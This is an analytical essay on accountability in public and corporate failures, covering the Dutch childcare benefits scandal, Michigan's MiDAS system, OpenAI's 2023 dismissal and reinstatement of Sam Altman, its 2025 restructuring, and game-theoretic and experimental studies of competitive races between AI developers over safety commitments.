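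Two other practices made this "all or nothing" approach worse. When investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud, the authority sometimes stopped payments to all of its clients before examining any of them individually. Officials spoke of "80% wrong/20% correct", but had no data to support this ratio. If staff decided that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, the parent could not get an affordable repayment plan and had to clear the debt in 24 monthly instalments. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority put 25,000 to 35,000 people in this category. The government later reviewed a random sample of these decisions and found that 94% were unjustified by its current standards.

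The risk model came into use after 2013, when news of a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits with false addresses caused a political uproar. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and flagged suspicious ones for staff, who could ask for more documents. It used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. If staff had recorded honest mistakes as incorrect claims, the model would have learned to select people who resembled those who had made them.

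The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of childcare benefit claimants' nationality was discriminatory, and in December 2021 fined it €2.75 million for its handling of that data. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Since one public body was fining another, taxpayers bore the cost.

The model affected who came under suspicion, but it was probably not the main cause of the harm. The authority had adopted the all-or-nothing approach several years before the model, and it often investigated whole groups of parents because of the agency they used. Without the model, the authority would still have ruined families, though perhaps a smaller share of them would have been foreign.

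### "Unprecedented injustice" and the government's resignation

A Dutch parliamentary committee held hearings under oath in November 2020 and published its report a month later. *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020) concluded that all three branches of the state had broken basic principles of the rule of law.

Parliament and the cabinet had passed an inflexible law. In 2004 the government's legal advisers had recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because an office making so many payments had to apply the rules mechanically. Yet the law did not require the all-or-nothing approach. When the tax authority consulted the state's lawyer in 2009, he saw room to reclaim only part of the money and called the strict reading merely "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading. The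 Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it until October 2019, and officials took the rulings as proof that they had no alternative.

The committee found that Prime Minister Mark Rutte and the responsible ministers had helped start the hard line on fraud but had not known everything officials did to enforce it. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister until 2014, at first wanted parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions, but gave way after the court sided with the tax authority. His successor, Eric Wiebes, supported a softer rule but did not pursue it. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, received letters from affected parents. The finance ministry administered the allowance and the social affairs ministry set the policy, so each could refer complaints to the other. Weekers and Wiebes complained that a "layer of loam" between them and their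 officials kept bad news from reaching them.

The committee mainly blamed institutions, but it also named people. DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported that the committee criticized Wiebes in particular. But the committee could not have made findings like those against Withnell, because its mandate excluded lower-ranking officials.

The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, in what DutchNews (2021) called a gesture to show responsibility. Wiebes left politics and Asscher stepped down as leader of the Labour Party. The consequences for Rutte were slight, as his party won the election two months later and he formed another government with the same four parties. A second parliamentary inquiry then investigated how the scandal had been possible. Its members concluded in 2024 that the authorities had been blind to people, justice and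 rights, and that politicians and the press had helped create hype about fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

### Naming people and blaming institutions

The two approaches differed less in punishment than one might expect, as neither country convicted anyone. Australia's inquiries led to fines, demotions and two findings of corruption, while the Dutch inquiry brought down a government that soon returned to office. In January 2021, after the practices had ended, Dutch prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

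Identifying who knew what led to more compensation for the victims. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, he said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then obtained documents and testimony about who had known what. The victims' lawyers used that evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, over four times the original compensation.

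Dutch parents each received more money, and did not have to prove which official was at fault. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all applications, more than 69,000 in total, according to a progress letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication site. It had paid more than €1.7 billion by then, an average of about €40,400 per victim, according to figures given to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). This implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims. In Australia, Holmes had advised against a compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and preferred to raise welfare payments for everyone, SBS reported.

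The Dutch experience lends some support to her worry about complexity. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, relying on seven people close to the assessments and on internal messages, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents, nearly half, had not really been victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and responsible politicians had ignored internal warnings about this for years, which delayed help for the real victims. The government was now too generous rather than too suspicious, but superiors had again failed to act on warnings from staff. If NRC is right, this problem persisted despite the cabinet's resignation and two inquiries into institutions.

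Sandra Palmen, the minister now in charge of compensation, was a legal specialist at the tax authority in 2017, when she wrote an internal memo that recommended compensating a group of wronged parents. Her managers rejected it. Few people seem better suited to replace those who failed, but in September 2026 she warned parliament that the compensation operation might miss its deadline of the end of 2027. One foundation was handling about 300 claims a month for additional damages and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Palmen inherited the operation, so its delays are weak evidence of her ability, but they suggest that appointing the right person is not enough.

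The Dutch state's liability is still growing. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to one affected mother's children because officials should have foreseen what eight years of demands would do to the family. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the judges stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling would not apply to all victims' children.

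Both countries changed their rules. By February 2026 Australia had implemented Holmes's recommendations on legal advice for budget proposals and on how departments answer the Ombudsman. The Netherlands replaced the all-or-nothing approach with proportionate repayment in December 2019, a year before the committee reported. That change followed press coverage, questions in parliament and the Council of State's reversal, so the inquiry deserves little credit for it. A hardship clause was added in 2020. The Netherlands kept the underlying design, and some 6 million households still receive their benefits as advances that they may have to repay, as the junior finance minister told parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2025).

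### Michigan and the recurrence test

A similar failure had begun in the United States before Robodebt. In October 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. For almost two years, it could decide that someone had committed fraud without human review. It spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. It also sent questionnaires to suspects and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the benefit back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. When the unemployment agency reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings, it reversed 93% of them. About 40,000 people had faced false accusations, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

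The three agencies worked under different laws and answered to different parties: conservatives in Australia, Republicans in Michigan, and coalitions in the Netherlands that for much of the period included Labour. It is unlikely that all three happened to hire unusually callous officials. All three were under political pressure to recover money from people who could rarely afford to contest the claims, and their procedures left those people to prove their innocence. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million a year for extra checks on condition that it recoup the sum by reducing incorrect payments. Robodebt's projected savings likewise gave the department a reason not to look closely at whether the debts were real. Budget targets can thus affect agencies in some of the ways that competition affects companies.

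The turnover of ministers also suggests systemic causes, because the practices outlasted most of them. Four people ran Australia's human services portfolio between the scheme's design and its end, one of them twice. In the Netherlands, three successive junior finance ministers inherited the all-or-nothing approach.

The three welfare scandals are stronger evidence of recurrence than the two shuttle accidents, because they involved separate agencies. They show that such failures can happen under these conditions, but a fair test would also count the welfare agencies that faced the same pressure and avoided failure.

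The fact that such failures recur does not excuse officials who were warned. Pressure to save money may explain why Withnell's department wanted averaging, but it did not force him to tell his colleagues that the scheme would not use it. Others in the same system objected, including the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice, the tribunal members who ruled against averaging, and Palmen, who put her career at some risk. Their failure to stop the practices supports the systemic explanation, but their objections are evidence that Palmen's superiors could also have acted differently.

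This reply is harder to apply to the most damaging Dutch decision, the choice of the strict reading in 2009. The state's own lawyer had given the authority a milder option, so somebody decided against it. But the official account that the parliamentary committee relied on did not make clear who. This is an example of the problem of many hands, and even a law that made officials personally liable would be useless without a record of who made the decision.

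## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. They held one person responsible, whereas the Dutch inquiry could not establish who had chosen the harshest reading of the law. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. People still disagree about whether the directors picked the wrong person, handled the dismissal badly or had no chance of succeeding.

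### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The non-profit raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, non-profit representatives and former employees. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars, largely for computing power, and they set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money.

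OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns beyond that belonged to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

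Investors had no seat on the board, as The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explained. The directors also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a licence only to technology developed before that point. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

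The protections were weaker than they looked. GeekWire, a technology news site, studied more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit and reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had doubted in 2019 that such a high cap would constrain anyone. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the investors' money at that stage, which gave it an effective veto over mergers, payouts and changes of structure. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft alone for its computing power. The board could still dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone.

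### Five days in November

By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders decided to dismiss Altman. On the evening of Thursday 16 November they told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that she would take over. Murati told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, at noon on Friday. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he and the head of research resigned that night.

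On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, because it would have to match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

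On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman return. About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, out of roughly 770, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The signatories warned that they might leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days. Sutskever, who had helped organise the dismissal, also signed.

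The employees also had money at stake, because a pending deal would have let insiders sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Rachyl Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, considered the deal effectively dead after the dismissal. A columnist at Fortune (2023) understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft the letter. The signatories may still have been sincere, since an employee could fear for her shares and also think the board incompetent.

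Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. The three directors who left were all known to worry about harm from AI, as the business school IMD noted.

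### The case against Altman and the case against the board

Toner explained the decision on a podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. Fortune (2024) reported that she and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman later answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" based on existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

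Several colleagues described similar behaviour under oath in 2026. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). He had spent a year gathering the evidence. McCauley testified that the board had heard of others at the company copying Altman's dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied deceiving the board. The accounts are not fully independent, because Toner and McCauley acted partly on what Sutskever had told them. Murati's testimony is harder to discount, because she had campaigned for Altman's return.

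The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dispute to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also criticised the old directors for acting hastily, without warning the company's main partners, completing an inquiry or hearing Altman's side.

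The directors who commissioned the review got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had a motive to keep him, and they released only a summary. The criticism of the old board's procedure is still convincing, because the public record of those five days supports it. WilmerHale found that the old board had not expected to destabilise the company. It should have expected this, because a large share sale was pending and a partner had invested $13 billion, by Fortune's (2023) figure.

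A better-prepared board could have finished an inquiry before dismissing Altman and found a successor who did not want him back. Secrecy made sense before the dismissal, because a warning would have given Altman and Microsoft time to organise. There was much less reason for it by the following Monday, when hundreds of employees and the board's own new chief executive were demanding reasons and the directors had Sutskever's memo.

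### Could any board have won?

Toner and McCauley came to blame incentives as well as Altman. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), they argued that a company developing advanced AI cannot be trusted to govern itself under pressure to make a profit, and called for government regulation. This explanation reflects better on two directors who had failed in their attempt to remove Altman, but other evidence supports it.

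The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone else stay. Employees could take their skills elsewhere, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Microsoft also had a lot of money at stake. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, had told Microsoft's board to expect a $92 billion return on its investment in OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Toner testified that the offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, California Insider reported. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with no staff while its former researchers built the same technology at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

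Sutskever's reversal is the closest thing to a test of whether replacing the directors would have changed the outcome. He had written the case against Altman, and he testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. If the person who knew the accusations best gave way, other directors in his position probably would have too. But he changed sides after the board had already lost most of the staff's trust, so his reversal doesn't show whether the board would still have faced 700 signatures on Monday if it had explained itself on Friday.

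Some people infer from text messages sent on 21 November that Microsoft also chose the new board. Nadella and his colleagues discussed candidates with Altman, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to competitors. He later testified that the board could have ignored him. The messages published by GeekWire partly support his account. Nobody on Microsoft's list joined the first three-member board, and Summers joined it even though Smith had called him too risky. But one of Nadella's suggestions, the former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann, became a director the following March. Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff probably mattered more than its opinions of the candidates.

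Other critics blamed the structure itself. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argued that four appointed directors should never have held so much power with so little duty to explain themselves, and proposed corporate governance that better represents the public. Such governance might have produced a fuller explanation of the dismissal in November 2023, but it would not have stopped employees from leaving.

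Cruise, the robotaxi company, is a rough comparison. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned two days after Altman's dismissal and did not return. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, had both formal control and the money. Vogt had also presided over a public scandal, which made him less attractive to potential backers. Boards do succeed in removing chief executives, but OpenAI's directors were unusual in trying to do so against the wishes of both the main investor and nearly all the staff.

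The two readings therefore explain different failures. If the testimony is accurate, Altman's conduct was a major reason the board could not oversee the company. His return owed more to the staff's shares and Microsoft's offer, although the directors' silence made it much easier for their opponents to unite. Better preparation might have kept more of the staff on the board's side, but nobody can say whether it would have kept enough of them for the dismissal to stand.

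### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would end its capped-profit structure. Under its first plan, the non-profit would have given up control of the business. *Not for Private Gain* objected that this would remove most of the safeguards Altman had described to Congress. It appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's duties to the public. OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks with both offices, according to *Built to benefit everyone*, by its chairman (Taylor, 2025).

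The deal closed on 28 October 2025 and removed the caps on profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. It owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. An independent panel, rather than the board alone, would now have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology until 2032 whether or not the panel confirmed such a claim.

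Financial pressure again drove the change. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year, and the restructuring needed Microsoft's approval. Most of the directors had joined since 2023, so the return of this pressure supports the systemic explanation. The attorneys general, by contrast, had no shares in OpenAI and no staff there to lose, and the non-profit kept control after they intervened.

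It remains uncertain how much control the Foundation's legal right to appoint the company's directors gives it in practice. The 2023 board had the power to replace the chief executive, but it failed for reasons that this right does not address. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. However, OpenAI now buys computing power from several suppliers, so a future board would depend less on any one of them.

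### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competing AI company. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves and accusing Microsoft of helping them. According to Ruwitch (2026), he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to restructure OpenAI by dismantling the for-profit company and sending up to $150 billion to the non-profit.

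After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had filed his suit too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury's role was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations. The outcome is therefore not evidence that Altman was honest or that the restructuring was proper. One of Musk's lawyers responded to the verdict with the word "Appeal".

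The testimony and documents are more useful than the verdict, although Musk's side selected many of the documents. According to Murati's deposition, the goal OpenAI's staff cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told them that Microsoft required it before investing again. Commercial pressure was thus already strong a year before the dismissal and before ChatGPT made the company famous.

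Musk's expert on non-profits, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, testified that a board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. He assumed that Musk's version of the facts was true, and Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, but few specialists would dispute the principle. Nadella said under questioning that he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026. If there were none, the directors had no staff to check what Altman told them. Any chief executive could have controlled what such a board knew, though not all would have abused that position.

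### How much do leaders matter?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors and investors both assumed that Altman mattered a great deal. The directors thought the company would be better governed without him, and the investors feared that his departure would leave it worth little. Researchers have tried to measure how much leaders contribute, with mixed results.

Jones and Olken's study of national leaders who died in office has the cleanest design. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, roughly in the top sixth, raises annual economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points. This effect is large for one person, and it was strongest where leaders faced few constraints. OpenAI's board was supposed to constrain Altman, but if he controlled what information it received, he was freer than the organisation's charter implied.

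Studies of companies give smaller figures. Lieberson and O'Connor (1972), in *Leadership and Organizational Performance*, followed 167 large American companies over 20 years and divided the variation in their results among the year, the industry, the company and its leader. Changes of leader accounted for about 15% of the variation in profit margins, less than either the industry or the company. Their method credited leaders only with what the other factors left unexplained, which may have understated leaders' influence. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked senior managers who moved from one company to another. Adding the managers' identities to the analysis explained, on average, about four percentage points more of the variation in how companies invested, borrowed and organised themselves. But a company may hire a new manager because it has already decided to change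 direction, in which case the manager did not cause the change.

Chance is another problem, because most chief executives serve only a few years, and a run of good or bad luck in that time can look like skill or the lack of it. Fitza (2014) calculated that luck alone could produce much of the effect that earlier studies had credited to chief executives. Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied that the effect is still well above chance when measured with a better statistical method.

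*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) avoided some of these difficulties by studying Danish companies whose chief executives went into hospital. Profitability fell while they were away, but there was no comparable effect when other senior executives were ill. The damage was greater in growing companies and in industries that depend on highly skilled staff. OpenAI fits both descriptions, so its investors had some reason to worry. But hospital stays are better evidence of the effect of a temporary absence than of how a company would do under a permanent successor.

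People may also believe in leaders more than the evidence warrants. *The Romance of Leadership* (Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich, 1985) found that newspaper headlines about 34 large American companies mentioned leadership more often when a company was doing well. In the paper's experiments, participants who read short descriptions of a company's results gave the leader more of the credit for very good results, and more of the blame for very bad ones, than they did when results were moderate.

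OpenAI's results in 2023 were about as extreme as business results get, so employees and investors probably gave Altman too much credit for them. Critics who trace all of OpenAI's later conduct to his character may be making the same mistake by giving him too much blame. Employees' belief in Altman still mattered, even if it was exaggerated, because his dismissal threatened the company's existence once enough of them were ready to leave with him.

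These figures all measure growth, profits and investment, but OpenAI's directors complained about what their chief executive told them. A chief executive can have a modest effect on a company's profits and still control almost everything its board hears. The crisis also did not test what would change under a different chief executive, because Murati and Shear together ran OpenAI for less than a week.

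## Voluntary safety commitments and the race between developers

OpenAI's staff could force the return of Sam Altman in 2023 partly because another company was ready to hire them. Competition also puts pressure on safety promises. Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have voluntarily promised to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, later loosened their promises and cited competitors as a reason. If any company in their position would have done the same, the race is mainly at fault. But nobody can observe how these companies would behave without competitors, so the case for blaming the race depends heavily on theory.

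### A model of the race

Much of that theory goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

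A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by an amount D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. The next team, the follower, has two options:

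- **Overtake the leader.** The follower can win only if its own safety is below s − D, where s is the leader's safety. Its AI would then succeed with a probability below s − D, so this option is worth less than s − D.
- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. This option is worth (1 − e) × s.

The follower lets the leader win if (1 − e) × s is at least s − D, or equivalently, if e × s is no more than D. The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing is therefore s = min(1, D/e).

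| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

With an enmity of 0.5, for example, the follower would have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win. Letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, an expected value of 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

Enmity is a trait of the teams, so the actors matter even in this systemic model. With the same lead, mild rivals avoid disaster altogether, while bitter ones probably cause it. Armstrong and his colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the calculation above depends only on the follower's. Appointing a less hostile chief executive would therefore not let a leading company take extra precautions, unless its rivals also became less hostile or the new chief executive was prepared to lose.

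Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability or if both capabilities are public. With five teams, it rises from 80% to 83%. A leader has more reason to cut precautions if it can see that a rival is close behind. Publishing test scores may therefore do some harm by showing developers how close their competitors are. This is not an argument against publishing safety measures, which the model does not cover.

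The danger also depends on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. If differences in skill matter twice as much as skipping precautions, two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's have no reason to cut safety. Armstrong and his colleagues thought that this balance depends largely on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which skipping precautions gains little speed.

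### The most reckless competitor

In later models of the race, individual companies have more influence. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed that every competitor ends up with a product and that a product with fewer restrictions wins more of the market. In the model, everyone suffers a catastrophe if the least restricted product crosses a danger threshold that nobody knows in advance.

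Under these assumptions, each company has a reason to match the least careful one. The others already face the full risk from that company's product, so they can loosen their own restrictions to the same level without adding to the risk, and doing so makes them more competitive. The company that values victory most determines how lax they all become, even if they differ greatly in how they weigh victory against survival.

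If Polborn is right, a more cautious leader at the most reckless company would make every company safer, while a more cautious leader anywhere else would change nothing. The most reckless company could then be at fault for its own behavior, even if its competitors' behavior has a systemic cause.

However, the developers' character stops mattering if a slight technological advantage is enough to win the race. They all then drop their safety restrictions entirely, even if none of them values winning much compared with survival. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether second place in AI is worth having. The large businesses of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggest that second place has been worth having so far, but people who expect a sudden leap in capability think this will change.

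Polborn also concluded that two competitors are the worst case when they fear catastrophe much more than they value victory, because with more competitors a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins. By contrast, a later model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) implies that more competitors increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* supposes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The two models therefore have different implications for whether merging AI companies would help. In the earlier model, restrictions reduce competitive strength but have no other drawback, while in the later one safety work uses up money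 and staff.

The 2026 model also offers an explanation for why some company heads warn of catastrophe while spending billions to move faster. In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Bueno de Mesquita added that such firms can have selfish reasons to support common rules, because these relieve the pressure to keep up. This would help explain why heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026, though it does not prove that they were insincere.

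In the model, extra resources always bring AGI closer. They also make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the resources on precautions, but more dangerous when there are more. A government that restricts computing power without knowing whether its industry is above or below that number could make AGI less safe.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Collective-action theory offers a more general way to judge whether restraint is possible. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) sets out five conditions for what it calls a structural tragedy. There are several independent actors, each can either hold back or do something that harms the others, and each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do. All would be better off if everyone held back, but obstacles make an agreement hard to enforce. The best-known example is the prisoner's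 dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had.

Players who interact repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation by each cooperating until someone cheats, and then stopping. This works if they care enough about the future and can detect and punish cheating. Dasdan cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities have successfully managed shared resources where groups were small, boundaries clear, monitoring effective and penalties graduated. Frontier developers are few and interact often, but outsiders can see little of what happens during training, and no developer can penalise another for breaking a promise.

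Dasdan also scored several problems by how hard they make cooperation. The governance of transformative AI scored worst, ahead of climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. Dasdan verified the arithmetic with proof-checking software, but the scores are one person's judgements, so the ranking deserves little weight.

Other researchers doubt that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, studied competition between states to build artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. The usual case for racing assumes that such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argued that on those assumptions a race would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. They concluded that the states face a trust dilemma, in which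 each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will, and races only out of fear that the other won't. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argued that going fast is not clearly in a racer's own interest.

The right remedy depends on which dilemma the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with fines. In a trust dilemma, inspections that show each side what the other is doing may be enough. Beliefs also matter more in a trust dilemma, so a leader who persuades everyone that rivals will never stop may cause a race that nobody wanted.

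### An experiment with an artificial race

Few researchers have tested these theories on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did so in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a larger immediate reward. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

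A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The experimenters registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict how they played.

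In a further, unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both sides had just played safe, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern did not appear among players who had just made an unsafe choice.

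The experiment supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it cannot show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival. Two unsafe players also earned more in each round than two safe ones. The penalty fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas real AI developers may impose most of the harm on other people. That could make them more reckless than the participants, but they also answer to courts, customers and their own staff.

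### Does talk of a race create one?

Most of these models start from the assumption that developers are racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race is itself dangerous, because it can increase the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners. They looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

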